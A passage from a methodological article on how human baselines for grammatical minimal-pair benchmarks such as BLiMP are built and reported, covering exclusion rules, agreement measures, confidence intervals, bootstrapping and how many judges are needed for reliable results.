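Some people broke more than one rule, so the counts for each rule add up to more than the total number of people excluded. Only one person in the first experiment and three in the second were excluded for failing the fillers, which are the items most like controls. The pass mark was high enough to catch nearly anyone who was guessing. Each noun could go in one of two blanks, so a guesser had about one chance in 6,500 of getting at least 75% of 50 such items right. Nearly all the excluded people could do the task with real verbs but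 had trouble with the invented one.

The exclusions suit Wilson and Frank's question, which was whether people who have learned a verb in active sentences can use it in passive ones. People who never learned the verb can't help answer that. Wilson and Frank also applied the same pass mark on the fillers to the language models. But their human result describes only people who learned the verb, while a benchmark baseline is supposed to describe speakers of the language in general. A baseline study would need a very good reason to exclude 29% of its participants for poor results on sentences like those in the test.

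### Excluding people for disagreeing

Excluding participants for low accuracy can produce the agreement that a study is supposed to measure. *Visual Segmentation* kept recruiting until it had 48 people who answered fast enough and with more than 90% accuracy. If a grammar benchmark applied the same accuracy rule to its own test pairs, every remaining participant would match more than 90% of the labels, so the human baseline would be above 90% regardless of what speakers in general thought of the sentences.

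A milder rule has the same effect. Suppose a benchmark contains ten pairs in which neither sentence is better, so people can only guess and the true agreement is 50%. The researcher assumes that low scores reflect carelessness and keeps only participants who match at least seven of the ten labels. About 17% of participants do so by luck, and on average they match 74% of the labels. The exclusion rule alone has produced what looks like a moderately clear contrast.

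Excluding everyone who scores below half can remove speakers whose judgements genuinely differ from the majority's. If 60% of speakers always prefer the labelled sentence and the other 40%, who grew up with another dialect, always prefer its partner, this rule excludes the 40% and raises measured agreement from 60% to 100%.

The first experiment in *Looking forwards and backwards*, a study of how people interpret pronouns, was meant to confirm that speakers reject a violation called strong crossover. For example, English doesn't allow "Who did he say Mary likes?" to mean "Which person said that Mary likes him?" Three of the 22 participants gave average ratings that did not differ between the conditions. The researchers excluded them, taking this as a sign that they hadn't done the task as requested. That may be true, but people who did the task and didn't notice or mind the violation would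 have given the same ratings.

Excluding the three participants probably did little harm. If they had stayed in with a difference of zero, the average difference between the conditions would have been about 14% smaller. The researchers had few other ways to identify careless participants, because all 60 fillers were acceptable. Someone who rated every sentence as good would have looked fine on the fillers and stood out only on the test sentences. A few clearly bad fillers would have separated careless participants from those who disagreed about the test sentences.

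Excluding participants who disagree with the others is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Häussler and Juzek object that this rule assumes uncooperative participants are a small minority, which may be false. They add that honest participants' judgements vary too. In a label check, someone who regularly differs from the majority may be careless, or may be one of the few participants from a region where the label is wrong.

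### Fixing the rules in advance

Control items that are separate from the test pairs avoid the circularity, since participants can then disagree with any label in the benchmark and stay in the sample. But the researcher could still adjust the rules after seeing the results. Pass marks of six, seven or eight out of eight are all defensible, as are time limits of one, two or three seconds, which makes nine combinations. A researcher who tries all nine and keeps the one with the highest agreement will get a baseline that is slightly too high, perhaps without intending to deceive.

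Researchers should write down their exclusion rules, and preferably register them publicly, before collecting the data. A registered rule can still be a poor one. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the registered rule for the first study excluded people only if they failed the attention check and also got all three memory questions wrong, and none of the 481 participants did. The researchers reported this and changed the rule for later studies, requiring participants to pass the attention check and answer at least one memory question correctly, which excluded ten of 1,083 people. Changing a rule openly between studies is fine, but a short pilot, or the binomial calculation above, would have shown beforehand that the first rule was too weak.

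Some researchers exclude nobody. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), which compares how well models and people can tell where someone in a picture is looking, kept participants who had failed attention checks. This has some merit because lapses of attention are part of how people perform. It is less convincing for a grammar benchmark, because readers want to know which sentence speakers prefer, and a click without reading doesn't show that.

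Whatever the rule, studies should report baseline accuracy with and without the exclusions. Popa and colleagues do this, noting that dropping six weak sessions would raise accuracy from 96% to 96.7%. Studies should also report how well the excluded people did on the test pairs, which few do. If 90 of 100 participants are careful readers with 95% accuracy on the test pairs and the other ten click at random, a pass mark of seven out of eight on the control items should exclude about 12 people, nearly all of them random clickers, and raise accuracy from 90.5% to 94.8%. The excluded people should match the labels on only about 58% of the test pairs.

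If the excluded participants match the labels on 85% of the sentence pairs, the rule has mostly removed people who were reading, and either the pass mark is too strict or a control item is faulty. If they match far less than half, some of them probably misunderstood the instructions. If they do as well as everyone else except in one or two paradigms, they may speak a variety in which the labels for those paradigms, and perhaps a control item, are wrong. In that case, the researcher should recheck those sentences before excluding anyone.

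## Calculating the baseline from the judgements

After the exclusions, the researcher has a table in which each row gives a participant, a pair and whether the participant's choice matched the label. The researcher can reduce this table to one number in several ways, which can give quite different results, as BLiMP's two human figures of 96.4% and 88.6% show.

### The BLiMP human study

Warstadt and colleagues drew five pairs from each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, and 20 people on Mechanical Turk judged each pair, for a total of 6,700 judgements. Participants had to be in the United States and report being native English speakers. They earned $0.25 for every five judgements, which the researchers estimated took one to two minutes, so the pay was about $7.50 to $15 an hour. The whole set cost about $335 before fees. Each batch included one attention check and a form field hidden from people that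 a program may fill in. The researchers dropped a few judgements from participants who turned out to be ineligible.

"BLiMP: The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English" reports two measures of human agreement with its labels. Majority agreement was 96.4%, meaning that most judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable in 323 of 335 pairs. Individual accuracy, the share of single judgements that matched the label, was 88.6%.

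Individual accuracy estimates how often one speaker agrees with the label on one pair, so it resembles a person's score on a test. Majority agreement estimates how many labels most speakers agree with, so it is the right measure for checking the labels. Majority agreement is usually higher, because a vote of 12 to 8 counts as a full success, but it can also be lower. In the invented example of pairs A to E in the first section, the first group matched the label in 83% of judgements but had a majority for it on only four of the five pairs (80%).

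The two figures can differ especially widely for a single paradigm. One BLiMP paradigm labels "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" acceptable and "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain" unacceptable. Individual accuracy was only 61%, yet the majority agreed with the label on at least four of the paradigm's five pairs. Both results would occur if 13 of 20 votes matched the label on four pairs and 9 of 20 did on the fifth. Figures for single paradigms are best cited from the corrected version of the paper, because Warstadt and colleagues found errors in the results tables of the journal version.

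### Some pairs divide people more than others

An individual accuracy of 88.6% could mean that every pair is a little uncertain or that a few pairs are very bad. The two figures together help distinguish these cases.

Suppose that every judgement on every pair had the same 88.6% chance of matching the label, independently of the others. A panel of 20 would then fail to reach a majority for the label only if ten or more judges went against it:

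P(10 or more of 20 against) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.114ᵏ × 0.886²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 10 to 20

This comes to about 0.00002, or 2 pairs in 100,000. The chance of finding even one such pair among 335 would be under 1%, but Warstadt and colleagues found 12. Random clicking can't explain them, since it doesn't reverse majorities. People must disagree with the label much more often on some pairs than on others.

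The milder disagreements are also spread unevenly across pairs. Tang and Qu counted 50 pairs with support below 0.75 in the released file of BLiMP judgements, whereas there would be about seven if disagreement were equally likely on every pair. The file has 348 pairs, presumably because it includes paradigms that BLiMP rejected. Those paradigms probably also explain much of the difference between the 12 pairs without a majority and the 19 that Tang and Qu found, though Tang and Qu also counted ties against the label.

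The 12 worst pairs account for only a minority of the mismatches. If an average of 40% of judges chose the labelled sentence in these pairs, they contributed about 144 of the roughly 760 judgements that went against the label. The rest came from pairs where most judges matched the label and about two in 20 did not. Some of these judges may have disliked the labelled sentence, and others may not have read it. Half of all random clickers would pass a single attention check, and if careful participants matched 95% of labels, 14% random answers would be enough to lower individual accuracy to 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues call individual accuracy a conservative measure of human agreement, which seems right.

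The same two percentages would mean something quite different with three judges per pair. If each judge independently has a chance *p* of matching the label, a majority of three matches it with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.886 this is 96.4%, which happens to match BLiMP's majority figure. With three judges, BLiMP's two figures would therefore be what one would expect if all the pairs were equally good. Readers cannot interpret a majority figure without knowing how many judges it is based on.

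### The four-of-five rule

Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm if the majority of annotators agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs. Two further paradigms failed this test and are not in BLiMP. The rule excludes most paradigms in which the majority of pairs are bad, but it often keeps those with a substantial minority of bad pairs.

If a share *f* of a paradigm's pairs is bad, and the judges reject the label on every bad pair and no others, the paradigm passes when the sample contains no bad pair or one:

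(1 − *f*)⁵ + 5*f*(1 − *f*)⁴

| Share of bad pairs in the paradigm | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 19% |

A paradigm in which 20% of the pairs are bad (200 of 1,000) passes about three times in four. Requiring all five pairs to pass would cut this to 33%, but would also reject 23% of paradigms in which only 5% of the pairs are bad. A larger sample does better on both counts. With 20 pairs and at most one failure allowed, a paradigm with 20% bad pairs passes only 7% of the time, and one with 2% bad pairs passes 94% of the time.

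The rule also raises the published figure slightly, because Warstadt and colleagues used the same judgements to reject paradigms and to calculate the 96.4%. In each rejected paradigm, the majority agreed with the label on at most three of five pairs. Including these paradigms would lower the figure to at most 95.4% (329 of 345 pairs). Removing bad paradigms is sensible, but a fresh sample from the remaining ones would probably score a little below 96.4%.

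### How many judgements a judgement is worth

A different sample of pairs or people would have given a slightly different baseline. A 95% confidence interval shows how different, using a method that should capture the true figure in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook interval for a share *p* among *N* independent judgements is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

For a BLiMP paradigm with 100 judgements and an accuracy of 88.6%, this gives a margin of about 6 percentage points on either side. But the 100 judgements cover only five pairs. A single bad pair affects 20 of the judgements, so they contain less information than 100 judgements of 100 different pairs.

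The within-pair correlation ρ measures how strongly judgements of the same pair go together. It is 0 if all pairs are equally clear, and 1 if each pair gets the same answer from everybody. With *n* judges per pair, the number of judgements has to be divided by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

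The Romanian figures from Popa and colleagues suggest that a realistic value for ρ is about 0.1. With 96% of judgements matching the label, two participants would give the same answer 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of the time if all pairs were equally clear. They actually did so 93.1% of the time. ρ is the difference of 0.8 percentage points as a fraction of the gap between 92.3% and 100%.

For the BLiMP paradigm, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The 100 judgements then carry as much information as about 34 independent ones, and the interval widens from about 6 points either side to about 11. Doubling the number of pairs would narrow it to between 7 and 8 points, while spending the same money on doubling the judges per pair would narrow it only to about 10.

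Judgements by the same person go together too, since some people are more careful than others or speak a different dialect. When each judge sees many pairs, the design effect gets another term:

1 + ρ(pair) × (judges per pair − 1) + ρ(person) × (pairs per judge − 1)

Even a small correlation within persons matters if a few people judge everything. In *QFrBLiMP*, the same twelve students judged every pair, and 86% of their judgements matched the labels. A ρ(person) of only 0.01 would mean that the students' accuracies typically differed from the average by 3 or 4 percentage points. With that value and a ρ(pair) of 0.1, the design effect would be about 20. The 21,132 judgements (12 × 1,761) would then be equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and the interval would widen from about ±0.5 to about ±2 percentage points.

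### Intervals from real data

Researchers don't need to know ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the data. The method takes each judgement's distance from the overall average, multiplies the distances for every two judgements in the same cluster (here, a pair) and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

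SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1 ÷ *N*²) × the sum of those products

If judgements of the same pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive, and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was three times as large on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. As an invented example, suppose a paradigm has five pairs, each judged by 20 people, and the numbers choosing the sentence labelled acceptable are 20, 19, 19, 18 and 13. Accuracy is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 points either side using the ordinary standard error and 11 points using the clustered one.

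Five pairs are too few even for clustered standard errors. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which these errors tend to be too small. A simple alternative is to treat the five support values as the data and use the *t* distribution, which allows for small samples. This gives an interval of 89% ± 17 percentage points, which has an impossible upper limit of 106%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using such formulas for small samples. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 independent data points, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is right, the usual interval has zero width, so a BLiMP paradigm where the majority agreed with the label on each of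 the five pairs would get an interval from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width at a perfect score. For five pairs out of five, it runs from 57% to 100%. It also suits BLiMP's overall majority agreement, because each pair counts once however many people judged it. For 323 of 335 pairs, the interval runs from 93.8% to 97.9%. For clustered judgements, they recommend a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each pair has its own chance of a match and estimates how widely those chances vary. This model was the only method they tested that worked for clustered data at every sample size.

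### The bootstrap and mixed models

A larger study can use the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the study's own data. For a baseline, the researcher

1. draws as many participants as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. draws the same number of pairs as before, in the same way;
3. collects the judgements that the drawn participants made on the drawn pairs, counting a judgement six times if its participant was drawn twice and its pair three times;
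4. calculates the baseline from them.

After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes this way of resampling the rows and columns of a table separately.

Popa and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap repetitions. They resampled pairs within each phenomenon, which kept each phenomenon's share of the pairs fixed, and resampled participants within each of the five experiments. Their 96% baseline comes from 25,348 judgements of items in which one sentence breaks a rule, with an interval of 95.1% to 96.8%. The textbook formula, which assumes independent judgements, would give a quarter of a percentage point either side. The bootstrap interval is about three and a half times as wide, so the 25,348 judgements give roughly the same precision as 2,000 independent ones.

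The resulting interval may be slightly too wide. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) notes that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for such data, but that this one usually overestimates it only slightly. It does so because chance variation in single answers enters the calculation three times. By the formula in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, the interval would be about 30% too wide with 20 judges per pair, a ρ of 0.1 and no differences between people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), which concerns brain and model data, corrects this by also bootstrapping participants alone and pairs alone. The corrected variance is twice the sum of those two variances, minus the variance from resampling both.

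The bootstrap is a reasonable choice for a study with hundreds of pairs and dozens of people. Five pairs provide little information about other pairs, and resampling them can't add any. Bowyer and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples.

Mixed models, which came up earlier in the comparison of tasks, handle both sources of variation in one equation. For two-way choices, *Flexibility in data interpretation*, a study of how people read data, follows a recommendation to use a mixed logit model:

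log(chance of a match ÷ chance of a mismatch) = *b* + pair effect + person effect

Statisticians call the pair and person effects crossed random effects. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of reasoning, explains the term. Researchers can add other effects, such as one for whether the labelled sentence was on top.

Converting *b* back into a percentage gives the accuracy of a typical person on a typical pair, which is higher than the average accuracy because hard pairs pull the average down. If *b* is 2.5 and the two effects together have a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical accuracy is 92% but the average is 86%. To report individual accuracy, the researcher therefore has to average the model's predictions over pairs and people.

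### One set of judgements, several baselines

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) shows how much the human baseline depends on the statistic used to calculate it. The benchmark tests whether a model understands what a grammatical construction means, so participants judged plausibility instead of acceptability. They read a sentence such as "N1 bought N2 a gift", with names or nouns in place of N1 and N2, and chose the more plausible of two continuations, one naming N1 as the giver and the other N2. The baseline is calculated from these choices in the same way as from acceptability judgements.

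The researchers recruited 168 native English speakers on Prolific and kept only people who passed three kinds of attention check. Each person judged 16 items in about ten minutes for £1.50, and each of the 896 items got three judgements. The majority of judges chose the intended continuation on 96.65% of items, and all three gave the same answer on 83.59%.

Oba and Sugawara don't report individual accuracy, but their counts put it between 91.2% and 93.4%. The majority of the three judges was right on 866 items and wrong on 30, and the judges were unanimous on 749. Accuracy is highest if they were right on all 749, which gives 749 × 3 + 117 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 2,511 matching judgements out of 2,688, or 93.4%. It is lowest if they were unanimously wrong on the 30, which gives 719 × 3 + 147 × 2 = 2,451, or 91.2%. The last column of the table uses the same method.

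| Construction | Majority right | All three agree | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N1 covered N2 with a coat" | 97.32% | 91.96% | 95–96% |
| "He can't help N1, let alone N2" | 97.32% | 66.07% | 86–88% |
| "N1 kicked at the ball" | 67.86% | 44.64% | 49–71% |
| All nine constructions | 96.65% | 83.59% | 91–93% |

Individual judges erred about three times as often on the second construction as on the first. The majority figure is the same for both, so it doesn't show this difference in difficulty.

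The third construction is the conative, in which "at" leaves open whether an action, such as a kick, succeeded. Participants judged whether the action's success was clear or unclear. Half the items were ordinary sentences without "at", where it should be clear. The intended answer did not get a majority on 18 of the 56 items. The conative therefore accounts for 6% of all items but 60% of the failures, which the overall figure of 96.65% does not show.

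The baseline also depends on how items are weighted. The overall figure counts every item equally, and the conative has half as many items as most other constructions. Giving each construction equal weight lowers majority agreement to 95.1%, while leaving out the conative raises it to 98.6%. Weighting makes less difference in BLiMP, where individual accuracy is 88.6% if every paradigm counts equally and 89.2% if each of the 12 broader phenomena counts equally. Researchers should choose the weighting before they see the results, and the obvious choice is the one they use for the models.

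Some studies add Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement among judges exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*UrBLiMP* reports a kappa of 0.89 and an accuracy of 96.10%. Kappa depends heavily on how the researcher codes the answers. In the Romanian study, where two participants agreed 93.1% of the time, coding each answer as "first sentence" or "second sentence" makes chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.86. Coding the same answers as "matches the label" or "doesn't match the label" makes chance agreement 92.3% and kappa about 0.1. A kappa is close to meaningless unless the coding is reported with it, and the percentage of agreement is easier to understand.

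### What to report

Reports of human baselines often omit basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports of benchmarks for models that process images and text. Forty-nine had a human baseline and 47 of those gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for the participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also give a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's.

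A report of a forced-choice baseline should give at least individual accuracy and majority agreement, each with its counts and an interval, and the numbers of people, pairs and judges per pair. Individual accuracy should come first when the baseline is compared with a model's score, and majority agreement should come first when it is used to check labels. The two studies below show the difference between a typical report and a fuller one. The Romanian accuracy and majority figures are for the items in which one sentence breaks a rule.

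| | Warstadt and colleagues, English | Popa and colleagues, Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Not stated | 260 |
| Pairs judged | 335 | 493, of which 15 appeared in two experiments |
| Judges per pair in each experiment | 20 | 50 to 56 |
| Individual accuracy | 88.6% | 96% (24,336 of 25,348) |
| 95% interval | Not stated | 95.1% to 96.8% |
| Majority agreement | 96.4% | 487 of 488 items |
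| Agreement between two participants | Not stated | 93.1% |
| Breakdown | By paradigm | By phenomenon |

BLiMP's interval depends on the number of participants, which is missing. The 6,700 judgements make 1,340 batches of five, which could have come from anywhere between 20 and 1,340 people.

If the number of judges is even, the report also needs a rule for ties. *QFrBLiMP* had only two ties and broke them by choosing one of the two sentences at random. Tang and Qu use a stricter rule, under which a tie doesn't support the label. Their rule seems better for checking labels because it gives the same result every time.

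The most useful addition is a file of the individual judgements, with an anonymous code for each participant. Readers can then calculate any of these figures themselves, and others the authors didn't think of. Tang and Qu found only three public minimal-pair datasets that provide individual judgements, one of which is BLiMP.

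## How reliable the judgements are and how many judges are needed

Researchers who have the individual judgements can also estimate reliability, the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. The number of judges a study needs depends on which result has to stay the same when the study is repeated.

To check whether English speakers generally prefer a plural verb after a plural subject, a researcher would repeat the test with new agreement pairs and new people. To find out how strongly speakers prefer "The cats annoy Tim" to its partner, the researcher would show that same pair to new people. To find out how steady one speaker's judgement is, the researcher would ask the same person about the same pair again. These checks can give different results, so a contrast may appear in every study even though people change their answers on some of the pairs.

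### Asking the same people and new people

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) measured how reliable judgements of single pairs are. It used one random pair for each of the 150 published examples that Sprouse and colleagues had tested, for a total of 300 very varied sentences.

Participants on Mechanical Turk did 40 trials in each of two tasks. One group made forced choices between the matched sentences of a pair and also did magnitude estimation. Another group rated single sentences using five buttons from "Bad" to "Good", and chose between sentences drawn at random from all 300. Both groups then spent a few minutes looking for the difference between two alternating pictures, so that they would forget their answers, and repeated the trials in a new order. Two further groups did the trials only once. After exclusions, 135 people had made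 the forced choices twice and 137 others had made them once, which gave about 36 judgements per pair in each round.

Researchers can analyse choices between random sentences by counting how often people chose each sentence, or by fitting a Thurstone model, which uses all the choices to place each sentence on a common scale. For each measure, Langsford and colleagues tested whether people significantly preferred one sentence of each matched pair, and whether the result changed in the later rounds.

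| Measure | Pairs out of 150 with no significant preference | Result changed with the same people | Result changed with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, matched pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Five-point scale | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Random pairs, Thurstone model | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Magnitude estimation, z-scores | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms only | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Random pairs, simple count | 49 | 26 | 27 |

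The differences in the first column are too large to be due to chance, but those in the other two may not be. A measure that never found a preference would also never change its result, so the columns have to be read together. Forced choice left the fewest pairs undecided and was still about as consistent as the rating scale. It also had the highest correlations between scores from different rounds.

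Every changed result in the table was significant in only one of the two rounds. One judge's change of mind can be enough to cause this. With 36 judges, a vote of 24 to 12 is significant under the test that Langsford and colleagues used, but 23 to 13 is not.

For forced choice, asking new people changed hardly more results than asking the original people again. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from people changing their own answers, presumably on pairs where they feel little difference, and less from disagreement between speakers. The whole session took an average of 38 minutes, so the repeat measures stability only over minutes. The comparison also uses group totals, in which one person's switch can cancel another's, so individuals may be less steady than the table suggests.

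### Significant results in the wrong direction

Langsford and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of 30 to 120 participants to see what smaller studies would have found. Forced choice needed fewer people than the other measures to give consistent results. But it was also the only measure whose results sometimes reversed, with a significant preference for one sentence in one round and for its partner in another. No reversals occurred in the full samples.

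Thirty participants provide only about eight judgements per pair, and by the same test a preference is significant if at least seven of the eight agree. Suppose that 55% of speakers prefer the labelled sentence. Eight judges will produce a significant vote for it 6.3% of the time and a significant vote against it 1.8% of the time, so about 22% of the significant results are in the wrong direction. With 36 judges, that share falls to about 6%. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a Type S (sign) error. Significant results in the right direction still exaggerate the preference, which the paper calls a Type M (magnitude) error, because significance with eight judges requires at least 88% of the votes when true support is 55%.

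Forced-choice results also differed from the linguists' judgements more often than results from the other measures did. In the full sample, participants significantly preferred the sentence the linguist had marked as worse in 14 of 150 pairs with forced choice, and in at most two with any other measure. Langsford and colleagues think most of the 14 are real preferences too small for the other measures to detect.

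Their scoring may be partly responsible. Participants could answer that the two sentences were equally acceptable, so the task was not a strict forced choice. Langsford and colleagues scored each pair by the share of answers for the "preferred option", presumably the linguist's choice, and counted "equally acceptable" together with votes for the other sentence. If 12 of 36 people chose the linguist's sentence, 4 chose its partner and 20 saw no difference, the score would be 33%, with an interval from 18% to 49%. That would count as a significant preference against the linguist, even though three times as many people chose the linguist's sentence as chose its partner. This could also explain why the other measures found no significant difference for most of the 14 pairs.

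Word association is another likely cause of at least one of the surprising results. When people saw the two sentences side by side, they chose "There are leaves green" over "There are leaves burnt", although the linguist's theory predicts the opposite and people who saw the sentences separately preferred "burnt". The sentences differ only in the last word, and "green" is strongly associated with "leaves". The people who had chosen between them made the same choice in the second round, while the new group showed no significant preference. Adding judges would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of the association. Another pair with the same pattern would probably not have such a strong association between two of its words, so Langsford and colleagues advise using several pairs for each contrast.

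### How many people it takes to detect a difference

Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, Sprouse and Almeida (2017) estimated power for forced choice, numbered scales, magnitude estimation and yes/no questions, using 50 differences of various sizes between real sentence types. They mostly picked smaller differences, since almost any design detects a large one. They had 144 people do each task, repeatedly drew random samples of 5 to 100 of them, and counted how often a test found the difference.

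The table gives the number of people needed for 80% power with a conventional significance test.

| Size of the difference | Forced choice | Numbered scale | Magnitude estimation | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | more than 100 | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Medium | 16 | 37 | 34 | 53 |
| Large | 11 | 17 | 18 | 25 |
| Extra large | 8 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

The sizes refer to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a *d* below 0.5 is small and one above 0.8 is large. When Mahowald and colleagues measured 100 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*, 66 were large, 15 medium and 19 small. About a dozen people making forced choices would therefore be enough for most contrasts that linguists publish. Forced choice helps most with small differences, where the other tasks fall short of 80% even with 100 people.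 It needs 30 people for these differences, or 54 under a stricter Bayesian test.

Five judges cannot produce a significant result for a single pair in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. If nobody has a preference, all five will still choose the same sentence by chance 6.25% of the time (2 of the 32 possible patterns of votes). This is one reason benchmark studies with three or five judges per pair provide little evidence about individual pairs.

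### Five people and five pairs

Mahowald and colleagues propose a way to test a contrast with only five people. The researcher writes five sentence pairs that show the same contrast in different words, and shows each pair to a different person. If all five choose the expected sentence, the researcher can expect about 91% of choices in a full experiment to go the same way, with a 95% interval from 75% to 100%.

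Five votes can support such a strong conclusion because the calculation adds what is already known about published contrasts. In the researchers' own forced-choice experiment, people preferred the expected sentence more than 75% of the time in 81 of 100 contrasts. Mahowald and colleagues summarize these results as a prior (a starting estimate) worth 5.9 votes for the expected sentence and 1.1 against it. After *n* unanimous votes,

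expected share = (5.9 + *n*) ÷ (7 + *n*)

For five votes, this is 10.9 ÷ 12, or 91%. Without the prior, a researcher would need 12 people who all agree to get an interval that starts at 75%.

They tested the procedure by repeatedly drawing five judgements from each of their 100 contrasts. On average, the five judgements were unanimous for 54 contrasts. People in the full experiment chose the expected sentence 92% of the time on these contrasts, and only 0.2% of the unanimous results came from contrasts where most people chose the other sentence. For contrasts where people in the full experiment chose the expected sentence more than 90% of the time, five judgements were unanimous 77% of the time.

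The prior doesn't transfer easily to a benchmark because it comes from English contrasts that linguists were confident enough in to publish. Pairs that a template generates in bulk and nobody has read deserve less initial trust. Mahowald and colleagues warn against using the prior where the researcher is unsure. It is also slightly optimistic, because they excluded participants who chose the expected sentence less than 60% of the time.

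Repeating the procedure until it succeeds also defeats its purpose. If 70% of speakers prefer a sentence, a group of five will be unanimous 17% of the time, but a researcher who tries four separate groups has a 52% chance of at least one unanimous result.

The procedure works best as a first check of a benchmark. Collecting five judgements for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms would take 335 judgements instead of 6,700. If every paradigm had BLiMP's average individual accuracy of 88.6%, about 30 of them would not get a unanimous vote, even if nothing was wrong with them. Mahowald and colleagues treat a split vote as a reason to look for a pattern in the five pairs and then run a larger experiment.

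### Why ranking pairs takes many more judges

Finding out which sentence people prefer takes far fewer judges than measuring how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 90% of speakers prefer the labelled sentence in a pair. Twelve judges have an 89% chance of producing a significant majority for it. Showing that another pair, in which 95% prefer the labelled sentence, is clearer than this one would take about 435 judges per pair for an 80% chance of a significant result. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judges needed, and the 5 percentage points between the two pairs are an eighth of the 40 points between 90% and 50%.

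High power therefore doesn't imply that scores are reliable. *Exploring power in response inhibition tasks using the bootstrap* (2025) found the same for tasks where people have to hold back a response. When different people took part in each condition, adding participants greatly increased power but had little effect on reliability, while adding trials per person greatly increased reliability and raised power more modestly. Reliability in that research means how well a task distinguishes one person from another, which takes many trials per person. Likewise, a benchmark author who wants to distinguish one sentence pair from another needs many judges per pair.

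As mentioned earlier, Tang and Qu found a correlation of 0.537 between the support values from two random halves of BLiMP's judges. The same split-half test gave 0.454 for *QFrBLiMP*. Both figures understate the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the judges. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If *r* is the reliability with a given number of judges, then with *k* times as many judges it is

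*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A BLiMP pair has about 20 judges, so each half has about ten. Doubling that gives 2 × 0.537 ÷ 1.537, or about 0.70. This means that roughly 70% of the variation in measured support reflects real differences between pairs and the other 30% is noise. Solving for *k* shows how many judges a target reliability requires:

*k* = target × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − target))

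For a target of 0.9, *k* is 0.9 × 0.463 ÷ (0.537 × 0.1), or about 7.8. The study would need about 78 judges per pair, or about 26,000 judgements for 335 pairs.

| Judges per pair | Expected reliability, BLiMP | Expected reliability, *QFrBLiMP* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

*QFrBLiMP* has a lower split-half reliability than BLiMP only because it had fewer judges, with 12 per pair and so six in each half. With equal numbers of judges, its support values should be slightly more reliable than BLiMP's. Tang and Qu had decided in advance to require a split-half reliability of 0.5, so they left *QFrBLiMP* out of their main test of whether models can replace human judges. Whether a benchmark meets such a threshold depends partly on how many judges it had.

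These projections are approximate. The formula assumes that additional judges would resemble the existing ones. Strictly speaking, it also applies only to ordinary correlations, and Tang and Qu used rank correlations.

### High agreement can mean low reliability

Split-half correlation depends on the number of judges per pair and on the choice of sentences. Both may help explain a correlation as low as 0.537, even though forced choice was the most reliable measure in the study by Langsford and colleagues. They had more judges per pair, and their pairs ranged from obvious contrasts to ones where people hardly noticed a difference, whereas in BLiMP support was at least 0.75 for 298 of the 348 pairs that people judged.

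Reliability compares the real differences between pairs with the noise:

reliability = variance of true support ÷ (variance of true support + variance due to chance)

If support is close to 100% for nearly every pair, true support hardly varies, and even a little noise can change the order of the pairs. For example, in a benchmark with equal numbers of pairs whose true support is 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the variance of true support is 0.0017. With 20 judges, the variance due to chance averages 0.0023, so the reliability is only 0.42. Yet the majority will agree with the label on practically every pair in every repetition.

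If the true support values are instead 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, the reliability rises to 0.85 because the pairs are easier to tell apart, but the majorities become less stable. On pairs with a true support of 0.50, 20 judges produce a majority for the label only 41% of the time. The second benchmark is therefore a better graded target for models, although its majority labels are much less stable.

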